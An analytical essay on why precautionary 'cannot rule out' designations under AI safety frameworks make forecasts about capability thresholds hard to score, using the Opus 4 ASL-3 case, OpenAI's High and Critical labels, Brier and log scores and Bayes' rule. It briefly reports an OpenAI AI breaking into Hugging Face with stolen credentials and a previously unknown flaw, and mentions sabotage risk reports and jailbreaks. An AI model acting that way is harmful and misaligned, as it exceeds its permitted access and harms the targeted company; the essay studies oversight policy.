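# Why Precautionary "Cannot Rule Out" Designations Make AI Threshold Predictions Hard to Score

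## Capability thresholds and how forecasts about them are scored

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish policies describing dangerous abilities a future model might have and what they will do once a model has them. Outside forecasters try to predict when that will happen and score their predictions. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had one of these abilities. Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, a question on which people bet play money, resolved yes on 23 May. One trader objected that Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model had the ability, and the question's creator replied that a model that needs the precautions counts.

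### From evaluation to safeguards

A safety framework is a developer's written policy for testing its models for severe risks and guarding against them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that defines their thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached, so there is always another tier to forecast.

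A capability threshold is a written level of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards. The threshold at issue in May 2025 was CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic defined it as the ability to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" to get, make or use such weapons. OpenAI's nearest counterpart is its High level for biology and chemistry, which means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Google DeepMind's version covers a model that gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". None of these definitions includes a test score, so careful people can look at the same results and disagree about what is "significant", "meaningful" or "severe". A few developers, including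 xAI and Magic, rely much more on quantitative benchmarks.

Capability thresholds are defined by what a model can do, although the underlying concern is harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that estimates of the likelihood and severity of harm from AI are still too unreliable to base decisions on, and that capabilities are easier to evaluate. They recommend that companies use risk to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those thresholds. The drawback is that this means using test results as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk.

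Developers go from a test to a safeguard in roughly four steps. The developer first evaluates the model and tries to draw out everything it can do. For biological weapons, this can mean trials of how much the model helps novices, automated tests on parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and sets of laboratory questions. The developer then compares the results with the wording of the threshold. Next, it makes a designation, which is a public decision to treat a model, or the company as a whole, as being at the threshold. Finally, it applies safeguards. Some limit misuse, such as filters that monitor conversations and block help with weapons, and others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft.

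Frameworks differ in how much evidence they require before safeguards apply. Amazon applies safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic required the higher standard both for models that had reached a threshold and for models it had not yet determined to be far enough below one. A model with mixed test results would therefore get the safeguards under Anthropic's wording but not under Amazon's.

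A developer can therefore end up making any of three statements:

- an affirmative finding, that the evidence shows the model has crossed;
- a rule-out, that the evidence shows the model is below the threshold;
- a precautionary designation, which treats the model as being at the threshold because a crossing could not be ruled out, without a finding that one occurred.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that month allowed the company to release a model in two cases: if the model was sufficiently far from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the required safeguards were in place. A model whose status was undecided got the same safeguards as one known to have passed a threshold. This is sensible safety policy, but an outsider who sees only the safeguards cannot tell the two kinds of model apart.

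### What a forecasting question contains

A forecasting question needs criteria for a yes or no answer, and those in the Manifold question are typical. It took its definition of ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) from Anthropic's original policy, where the term referred to systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that show low-level autonomous capabilities. The developer had to release such a model by the end of 2025, at least to a substantial group of outside testers.

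The resolver is the person or body that decides how a question came out. That decision, the resolution, is usually yes or no. A resolver may also void a question, so that no forecast on it counts; platforms label this annulled, ambiguous or N/A. The resolver of the ASL-3 question was its author, who promised to put large weight on Anthropic's statements and on general consensus but kept the right to overrule both. He could also resolve it to a percentage in case of genuine uncertainty, though he thought this highly unlikely.

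On Manifold, a trader's result is a profit or loss in play money. Forecasting tournaments and researchers more often compute a score from the probability the forecaster stated and the outcome the resolver declared. The ground truth, meaning the fact the forecast was about, affects the score only through the resolver's decision.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Write q for the stated probability of yes, and o for the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The two most common scores are:

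Brier score = (q − o)²

Logarithmic score = −ln q if the outcome is yes, −ln(1 − q) if it is no

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. A forecaster who gives every question a 50% probability gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69 on each one, which is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing. The two scores differ most for extreme forecasts. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic score, which later forecasts cannot offset.

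Both are proper scoring rules: a forecaster expects her best score by stating the probability she believes. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If she believes p and states q, she expects

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) depends only on her belief, so her stated forecast doesn't affect it. The term (q − p)² is zero when she states p and positive otherwise. If she believes 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 if she states 70% and 0.25 if she states 90% to look decisive. For the logarithmic score, setting the derivative of −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) with respect to q to zero also gives q = p.

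This guarantee has an important limit for capability thresholds. In the proof, p is the forecaster's probability that the resolver will say yes. That is very nearly her probability of the event when everyone agrees on what counts as a yes, as with an election or a rainfall total. The two probabilities can differ widely for a capability threshold.

### Four events that pass for one

"The model crosses the threshold" can mean that the model has the capability. This is the ground truth, but nobody observes it directly. Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?* used this meaning and counted the date the model finished training, regardless of when anyone found out. It still needed observable evidence to resolve, so it relied on a public disclosure by a credible research institution.

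It can also mean that the developer finds that the model has the capability. Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* required a public statement asserting this "clearly, credibly, and without hedging". Another Manifold question was to resolve on the first clear disclosure that Anthropic had trained a model and found that it qualified, or N/A if Anthropic adopted a policy against disclosing such things. An affirmative finding is easy to recognise, but it may come long after the capability, or never, because a developer that has already put the safeguards in place has less reason to determine whether the model has the capability.

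A developer may also designate a model as a precaution because it cannot rule the capability out. That designation depends at least as much on the evidence as on the model. A developer with better tests can rule out more, so the same model could receive a precautionary designation at one company and be cleared at another. When a developer announces such a designation, an outsider has to work out whether the model became more dangerous or the tests stopped being informative.

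Finally, the phrase can mean that the developer has switched on the safeguards. Of the four meanings, this is the easiest for outsiders to verify but the least closely tied to the model's actual capabilities, since a developer can switch safeguards on for reasons that have little to do with them. In May 2025, Anthropic said it wanted the protections ready before a model might need them and wanted to start improving them early.

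Question writers often conflate a model's capabilities with the safeguards applied to it, partly because the same terms can refer to either. ASL-3 began as a label for a kind of system and by 2025 was also the name of a standard of protection. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) noted that some practitioners use "capability threshold" for a capability paired with its mitigations, while others could take it to mean the capability alone. The 166 experts they surveyed generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, which would remove much of this confusion. Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* asks for a date "as reported by Anthropic", a phrase that doesn't specify what kind of report would count. FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*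 deliberately covers both meanings, resolving yes if Anthropic either formally states that a model crosses a next-tier threshold or activates equivalent safeguards.

A careful forecaster would give these events different probabilities. If she expects a developer with a rule like Anthropic's of May 2025 to follow it, her probability that safeguards are switched on must be at least the combined probability of an affirmative finding and a precautionary designation, because either one triggers them. Her probability that the model has the capability does not have to meet this condition. It could be well below her probability of a designation if she thinks the developer is cautious, or above it if she thinks the tests miss capabilities.

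In the newest case, reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, the relevant part of which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the test report a developer publishes alongside a model), Anthropic had written that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". But a forecaster who had said "no model will cross this year" and one who had said "Anthropic will declare the threshold met this year" could both claim to have been right. FutureSearch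 did not count the filing as a yes on its own question, reasoning that it named no model.

### One model, two rankings

Suppose two forecasters are asked, "Will the developer's next model cross the threshold by December?" Forecaster A says 20% and forecaster B says 90%. In November the developer releases the model with a precautionary designation and turns on the safeguards. If the model actually lacks the capability, one resolver might count the designation and resolve the question as yes, while another might require the capability itself and resolve it as no.

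| Forecaster and score | Resolver counts the designation: yes | Resolver counts the missing capability: no |
|---|---|---|
| A (20%), Brier | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| B (90%), Brier | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| A (20%), logarithmic | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| B (90%), logarithmic | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The ranking reverses although no fact about the model has changed. Switching from the Brier score to the logarithmic score makes the losing forecaster's penalty heavier. The gap between A and B changes by 1.40 Brier points from one column to the other, which still shifts the difference between their averages by 0.07 over twenty questions. Developers announce few threshold crossings in a year, so a forecaster who specialises in them has few other questions to average out the error.

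When vague wording lets a question resolve either way, the forecasts furthest from 50% have the most uncertain scores. If a resolver changes the answer from no to yes, the Brier score of someone who stated q changes by 1 − 2q. The change is 0.60 for A, 0.80 for B, and zero for anyone who said 50%.

A and B may not disagree. Both might believe that the model has a 20% chance of having the capability and a 90% chance of drawing a designation, but give different forecasts because they are answering different questions. Forecaster C holds the same two beliefs and thinks the resolver is equally likely to adopt either reading, whatever happens. Under any proper scoring rule, her best forecast is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.90, or 55%. She will get a respectable Brier score of about 0.20 if the question resolves yes and a mediocre one of about 0.30 if it resolves no. In either case, readers can't tell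 from her forecast how likely she thinks the model is to have the capability.

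## What a developer asserts when it cannot rule a threshold out

Anyone scoring a forecast about Claude Opus 4 has to work from the exact wording of Anthropic's 22 May 2025 announcement and the accompanying documents.

### The announcement, sentence by sentence

Anthropic first stated that it had activated the ASL-3 deployment and security standards together with the launch. This statement about its own conduct establishes that the safeguards were on, but not what the model can do.

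Anthropic then called the step precautionary and provisional, and wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold. The word "definitively" leaves room for evidence that leans towards a crossing, and "not yet" suggests that an answer would follow. Anthropic promised to keep evaluating the model but set no deadline. It might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold, but nothing visible had to change if it concluded the opposite, because the protections were already on. Later silence would therefore be consistent with either an unannounced conclusion that the model had passed the threshold or an unfinished assessment. Looking back later, Anthropic still called the step "a precautionary decision".

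Anthropic's reason was that Opus 4 had improved enough in knowledge and skills related to CBRN weapons that the company could no longer clearly rule out the ASL-3 risks. This is a claim about the state of the evidence. Anthropic also firmly ruled out the need for the stricter ASL-4 standard for Opus 4, and for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day. A question on whether Anthropic would find either of those two thresholds crossed at launch could resolve no with little dispute.

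It is less clear whether Anthropic had a choice. Anthropic described the safeguards as required for any model it had not cleared, but a few paragraphs later it wrote that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which had taken effect eight days earlier, has the same ambiguity. In the main text, Anthropic commits to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if it cannot clear the model, but in the footnote to that sentence it describes itself as choosing to implement the safeguards.

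According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 that it would apply these protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not determined that they were necessary. That model was Claude Opus 4, and its test results then left Anthropic unable to rule out the need for them.

To avoid the safeguards, Anthropic must show that a model is unlikely to reach the threshold even after foreseeable improvements from techniques that a moderately resourced group could use, such as better prompting or further training. It has to map the likely routes to harm, run tests that give strong evidence the model lacks the skills, try to draw out everything a realistic attacker could, and forecast how far results might improve before the next round of testing. A model that lacks the capability on release day can fail this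 standard because someone might add the missing part later. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that it may be unable to rule the risk out for a long period in which models are "not demonstrably close" to a threshold.

In Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company was "not claiming affirmatively" that it knew the model was risky, but felt it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". According to Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, he also told Time that Anthropic's modelling suggested a novice might be able to make a dangerous virus with the model's help. "Might be able to" is a fair paraphrase of "cannot rule out", but many readers will take it as a warning that the model can provide that help.

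Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether to accept a case that the model is below the threshold. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* pointed out that, in the October 2024 version, their only responsibility is to approve or deny this case. If they reject it, the safeguards apply, and nobody has to determine that the model has crossed the threshold.

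Outsiders struggled to distinguish a precautionary designation from a confirmed threshold crossing. One commenter on a critical forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, was confused about how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one treated as if it had. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that the designation "means" Opus 4 is powerful enough for potential use in creating bioweapons. Fortune (2025) mentioned that Anthropic was acting proactively, but then described models at the third safety level as meeting "more dangerous capability thresholds". A CNBC report carried by NBC DFW correctly said that the designation was a precaution and that Anthropic had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. A resolver who relied on press coverage could have reached either answer, depending on the article.

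### The evidence Anthropic gave

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models distinguishes rule-out evaluations from rule-in evaluations. A rule-out evaluation can establish that a model is below a threshold, because a model that misses the performance target almost certainly lacks the capability. A rule-in evaluation can establish that a model has crossed the threshold, but it sets a higher bar, typically requires trials with people, and is much harder to run. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out evaluations. When a model does well on one of these, the developer can no longer use the test to show that the model is below the threshold, but the result doesn't prove that the model has crossed it. As models improve, a developer that relies on such tests should therefore expect to say "cannot rule out".

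The test closest to the wording of the threshold was a controlled trial of weapons planning. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and the average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic divided each model's average by the control average and reported an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

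Anthropic had said that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule ASL-3 out. The margin of error supports that judgement. Anthropic gave the control group's average as 25%, plus or minus 13 percentage points, and an average of 22.5% would have raised the uplift to 2.8 with the same Opus 4 score.

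The trial could not have reached the upper line, the uplift of 5 that Anthropic associated with significant risk. The control group averaged 25%, so even a model that led to perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. The trial could therefore clear the model or leave the question open, but it could hardly prove that the model had crossed the threshold.

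The other tests with numerical lines pointed in different directions:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial, uplift | acceptable up to 2.8; significant risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | rule-out below 50%; rule-in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | rule-out below 50%; rule-in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge, questions at expert level | concern from 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
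| Virology questions with images | expert average of 22.1% | above | above |

In the long virology tasks, the model carried out a multi-step process on its own, and the scores reflect up to five attempts. Opus 4 passed the rule-in line on one of them, but Anthropic made no affirmative finding. Sonnet 4 was above the rule-out line on both, in the range that calls for more evaluation, but Anthropic still ruled ASL-3 out for it. A forecaster who correctly predicted every score in the table could have got the designations wrong, because Anthropic weighed the results together instead of relying on any single line.

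Some of the tests provided little evidence. Anthropic considered the image-based virology test saturated because even its previous model had beaten the experts. It considered the knowledge questions unreliable because people graded them. Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the models over three days, reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, but that it also kept making errors that would have stopped many actors. Every participant in the planning trial also ran into critical failures.

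Anthropic also did not know how uplift on a written plan in its tests translates into real-world uplift, or how much hands-on laboratory skill matters. A few weeks later, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, took up the same problem across the industry. On this evidence, "we cannot rule it out" was an accurate report, and a confident statement in either direction would have been harder to defend.

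### When a small probability is enough

A developer doesn't need to believe that a model has probably crossed in order to designate it. Suppose the developer puts the probability of a crossing at p. Needless safeguards cost C, and missing safeguards cost L. If it designates the model, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p)C. If it doesn't, the expected cost of being wrong is pL. Designating is cheaper when

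(1 − p)C < pL, which means p > C / (C + L).

The cut-off depends only on how much worse one mistake is than the other:

| Cost of missing safeguards, relative to needless ones | Designate when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |

These ratios are illustrative. Anthropic's policy contains neither a probability nor such a ratio, and no company could estimate L for a pandemic with much confidence. But it is hard to dispute that missing safeguards would do more harm than needless ones. A developer that waited until it was 95% sure would be acting as if needless safeguards did 19 times as much harm as missing ones.

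The formula counts the cost of safeguards only when they turn out to be needless, and assumes that they prevent the whole loss when they are needed. If the developer counts that cost in both cases, the cut-off becomes C/L, or exactly 5% when L is 20 times C. If the safeguards prevent only half of the loss, the cut-off rises to 10%. Anthropic expected its first implementation to be imperfect, so the higher figure may be more realistic, but it is still far below "more likely than not".

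An outsider can infer from a designation under this rule only that the developer puts the probability at about 5% or higher. The developer's estimate could be 6% or 90%, and the announcement would look the same either way unless the developer published the estimate.

### Why waiting for proof would be worse

Suppose a developer releases ten models over several years and gives each a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold. If L is 20 times C, it should designate all ten. On average, one will have the capability and nine will be "false alarms", so the expected loss from needless safeguards is 9C, compared with 20C from leaving all ten without safeguards. Designating all ten is therefore a good decision, but the developer would score very badly if it were judged on how often its designations turned out to be right.

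Determining a model's status also takes time, and Anthropic noted that it takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, which is when the answer matters most. A developer that released the model before finishing the research would expose the public to the risk in the meantime. Anyone who stole the weights during that period would still have them, whatever the research found. Unnecessary safeguards are easier to undo. Kaplan told Time that Anthropic could return to the lower standard if further testing showed that the model did not need the stricter one.

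Anthropic was not avoiding the harder tests either. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and showed one such trial, at Anthropic, and none at DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. Criticising Anthropic for publishing an inconclusive result would be unreasonable when the others had no result to publish. Anthropic also said plainly that it had not determined whether the threshold was crossed. Forecasters have difficulty because a rule designed to protect people has to apply before anyone knows whether a threshold has been crossed, and a prediction can't be scored until that is known.

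### What an outsider learns from a designation

How much a designation should change an outsider's mind depends on how often the developer designates models that have not crossed. Suppose she starts with a 20% probability that the model has crossed, and thinks that the developer would designate a crossed model 95% of the time. Write f for the chance that it would designate an uncrossed one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

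probability of a crossing, given a designation = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × f).

If f is 50%, this is 0.19/0.59, or about 32%. If f is 5%, it is 0.19/0.23, or about 83%. The table also shows what she should think if no designation comes. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Uncrossed models designated | Chance of a designation | Crossing, given a designation | Crossing, given none |
|---|---|---|---|
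| 50% | 59% | 32% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 23% | 83% | 1.3% |

With a cautious developer, a designation should move her only from 20% to 32%, so she should still think the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold. A resolver who treats the designation as proof is treating that 32% as 100%. Treating it as proof is more defensible when the developer rarely raises false alarms, but it will still be wrong about one time in six.

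Either developer would designate nearly every model that had crossed the threshold, so the absence of a designation is informative in both cases. An outsider can therefore probably learn more about Sonnet 4 from Anthropic's decision to clear it than about Opus 4 from Anthropic's precaution. This assumes that the developer's tests catch 95% of crossings. If they caught only half, the absence of a designation would be much less reassuring.

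Anthropic decided early to protect its next top model, which makes the safeguards themselves even weaker evidence. If a company would switch them on whatever the tests showed, seeing them on should leave her estimate at 20%. In the Opus 4 case, she can learn from Anthropic's separate statement that it could not rule out a crossing, and from the published results. For example, uplift rose from 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7 to 2.53 for Opus 4, which is evidence about the model that doesn't depend on when the company chose to act.

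### Why forecasters end up predicting the company

In the cost rule, p describes the developer's beliefs about the model, while C and L describe the developer's situation. If C halves and L stays the same, the cut-off falls from 4.8% to 2.4%, so a model with p between those values now gets a designation it would not have received before.

The filters for Opus 4 sometimes block legitimate requests and add what Anthropic called moderate computing costs. Anthropic also expected the security standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees. Once a company has built the filters and hired the security staff, designating the next model costs less, so designations should become more common even if the models stay equally dangerous.

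Readiness matters even more at launch. Under Anthropic's policy, a company that needs the safeguards but doesn't have them must find interim measures, such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model in the risky field. If these fail, it must withdraw the model. For an unprepared developer, C therefore includes a delayed or damaged launch, which gives it a strong motive to conclude that the model is below the threshold. C was smaller for Anthropic because it had already prepared.

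Anthropic had also made the standard somewhat easier to meet. In its policy revision of 14 May, eight days before the launch, it removed sophisticated insiders, and all insiders compromised by a state, from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand. It argued that the weapons risk comes from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but an outsider predicting whether Anthropic would declare itself ready in May would also have had to predict the revision.

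Claude competes directly with ChatGPT and, according to *Time*, was bringing in over $2 billion a year at the time. *Time* also reported Anthropic's argument that its policy gives it an economic incentive to build safeguards in time. But the same revenue also gives Anthropic a reason to avoid finding that a model needs safeguards the company lacks. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic reserved the option of lowering its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix on competitors.

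It is harder to tell whether a precautionary designation helps or hurts a company's reputation. It can make the company look responsible and its model look powerful, both of which may help with customers and regulators, but it can also lead to headlines about bioweapons. Companies will weigh these effects differently, and outsiders can only guess how.

A company can also respond to the same kind of doubt without making a designation. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk, similar to part of what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.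 Doubt about Opus 4 had instead led to a precautionary designation, so a forecaster who knew only how uncertain Anthropic was would have had trouble predicting both decisions.

Two forecasters might both give a model a 20% chance of having crossed the threshold. Under the illustrative figures above, the one who expects a cautious company should forecast a 59% chance of a designation, and the one who expects a company that rarely raises false alarms should forecast 23%. If the company makes the designation, their Brier scores will be about 0.17 and 0.59, even though they agreed about the model.

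## How designations by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differed from 2025 to 2026

Developers made many more public statements about capability thresholds after Claude Opus 4, and anyone scoring a forecast has to sort them by what the developer is claiming. Two further types are the early warning, in which a developer says a model is close to a threshold but has not reached it, and the forward-looking determination, in which a developer says it has met a threshold because of what it expects from future models.

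| Date | Model | Threshold | Operative words | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | High, biology | "on the cusp" | early warning |
| By June 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | first cyber level | alert threshold reached, level not reached | early warning |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | no "definitive evidence" | precautionary |
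| August 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | first CBRN level | alert threshold reached | early warning |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | "cannot rule out" | precautionary |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research (AI R&D-4) | "does not cross" | rule-out, with stated doubts |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | "cannot rule out" | precautionary |
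| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | first model at this level | designation, basis unclear |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 and CB-2, chemical and biological weapons | CB-1 treated as reached, CB-2 not | precautionary for CB-1, rule-out for CB-2 |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 | AI research | not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" | rule-out, with stated doubts |
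| 10 November 2026 | none (Anthropic as a company) | AI research | "we have met this threshold" | forward-looking |

No row contains a clear affirmative finding. OpenAI's statement of 1 September comes closest for a single model, and Anthropic's statement of 10 November comes closest for a company.

### Warnings that a threshold is close

In February 2025, OpenAI published the system card for deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, the threshold for its High level. It was saying that its models had not reached High and predicting that a later model would, but it gave no date.

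Five months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry without finding that it had reached that level. The designation therefore doesn't show that the February prediction was correct, and such a forecast can be impossible to score even when a developer makes it about its own models.

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. It also sets lower alert thresholds on its tests so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches one of these levels. By June 2025 it had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for the first cyber level without reaching that level, and that a revised model might reach it within months. In August it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons.

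An alert is easier to score than "on the cusp" because it compares a test result with a set threshold. But Google sets that alert threshold, and if it lowered it to get more warning, alerts would come sooner with no change in the models. Outsiders also can't tell from an alert how close the model is to the capability threshold itself. The next version might cross it, or progress might stall on some skill that the early-warning test leaves out.

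The terms are also easy to confuse, since a model that "reaches an alert threshold" has not reached the capability threshold. A resolver asked in June 2025 whether Google had found Gemini 2.5 Pro to be at its first cyber level should have answered no.

### Precautions at OpenAI

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer to carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it was taking a precautionary approach, and it switched on the safeguards for High. Anthropic had announced a similar decision for Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, but OpenAI uses the same word, High, for both the capability and the treatment. People retelling the decision can therefore easily change "OpenAI treats the model as High" to "the model is High".

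In August 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way. Outsiders learned much less from this second designation, because a developer that can't rule out a level for one model can rarely rule it out for a more capable successor without better tests. It will also have built the safeguards already. Counting designations would give two "crossings" in the summer of 2025, although the second was mostly a consequence of the first.

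Forecasters can therefore easily score well on repeated designations without knowing anything about biology. If a forecaster gives a 95% probability that each of the next ten flagship models will carry the same precaution, and all ten do, her average Brier score is 0.0025.

In February 2026, OpenAI gave its first High designation in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. High means roughly that a model removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence that the model reached this level but could not rule it out.

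Cyber capabilities can be tested more directly than biological ones. Testers can build a copy of a company's network and see whether a model breaks in, but they can't let novices try to make a dangerous pathogen. The results can still be inconclusive, because the definition depends on how well defended the target is, and a test network usually has no staff who notice the intruder and respond. A successful break-in may therefore overstate what the model could do to a real company. If the model fails, the testers may not have drawn out everything it could do.

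### How Astra became Critical in 25 days

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, reached Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. On 1 September it designated Astra its first model at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later. A prediction of "Critical by 31 August" was correct if the 7 August statement counts, but missed by one day if only the designation does.

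OpenAI's April 2025 framework describes two ways for a model to reach Critical. The model can use tools to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards at this level during development as well as at release, so Astra's status mattered before release. OpenAI again acted before making a firm designation when, on 7 August, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

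Some relevant evidence predated both statements. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. The AI attacked a real target rather than a test network, although one flaw at one company is far short of "many" critical systems. Seventeen days later, OpenAI's designation was still only "cannot rule out".

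The most prominent evidence to appear between 7 August and 1 September concerned the same attack. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published reports that added detail about how OpenAI's agents had behaved in July, but this was not a test of Astra against the definition of Critical.

OpenAI may have changed its wording because test results in August convinced it, which would make the 1 September designation an affirmative finding. Or it may have needed to settle Astra's status before release and chosen the cautious answer, which would make the designation precautionary despite the firmer wording. The designation came two days before release, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

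The Critical label is much stronger evidence that a model has crossed the threshold if OpenAI rarely gives it to models that have not. Suppose an outsider put the probability of a crossing at 40% after the first statement, and thinks OpenAI would label a model that had crossed Critical 95% of the time. The news of 1 September should raise her estimate to only 44% if OpenAI would also give that label to 80% of models in the same position that had not crossed, but to 86% if it would give it to 10% of them.

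A resolver can safely record that OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, which is enough to resolve a question about designations. To resolve whether OpenAI found that Astra had crossed the threshold, the resolver would need a statement that ties the designation to evidence of a crossing.

The dates of these announcements are also an unreliable measure of the pace of progress. OpenAI designated GPT-5.3-Codex its first High model in cybersecurity, and designated Astra its first Critical one about seven months later. The time between models reaching those two levels of capability could be much longer or shorter, because GPT-5.3-Codex may have been below High, or an earlier model may already have been above it, and the basis for Astra's label is unclear.

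### Rule-outs that Anthropic trusted less

On automated AI research, by contrast, Anthropic kept concluding that its models were below the threshold, but with less and less confidence. It already expressed doubts in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. At that launch, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

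The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 therefore resulted from a promise Anthropic had made before the model came out. Such a report is normally associated with crossing the threshold, but an outsider who raised her estimate for Opus 4.6 after seeing it would have been reacting to a commitment about general capability.

If a developer rules out that a model has crossed a threshold but calls its assessment subjective, a question about the developer's finding should still resolve as no. But the rule-out is weaker evidence about the model itself. Suppose an outsider starts with a 20% estimate that the model has crossed the threshold, and thinks the developer correctly clears 95% of models that have not. If the developer wrongly clears only 5% of models that have crossed, a rule-out should lower her estimate to 1.3%. If its judgement has become so unreliable that it wrongly clears half of them,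 her estimate should fall only to about 12%.

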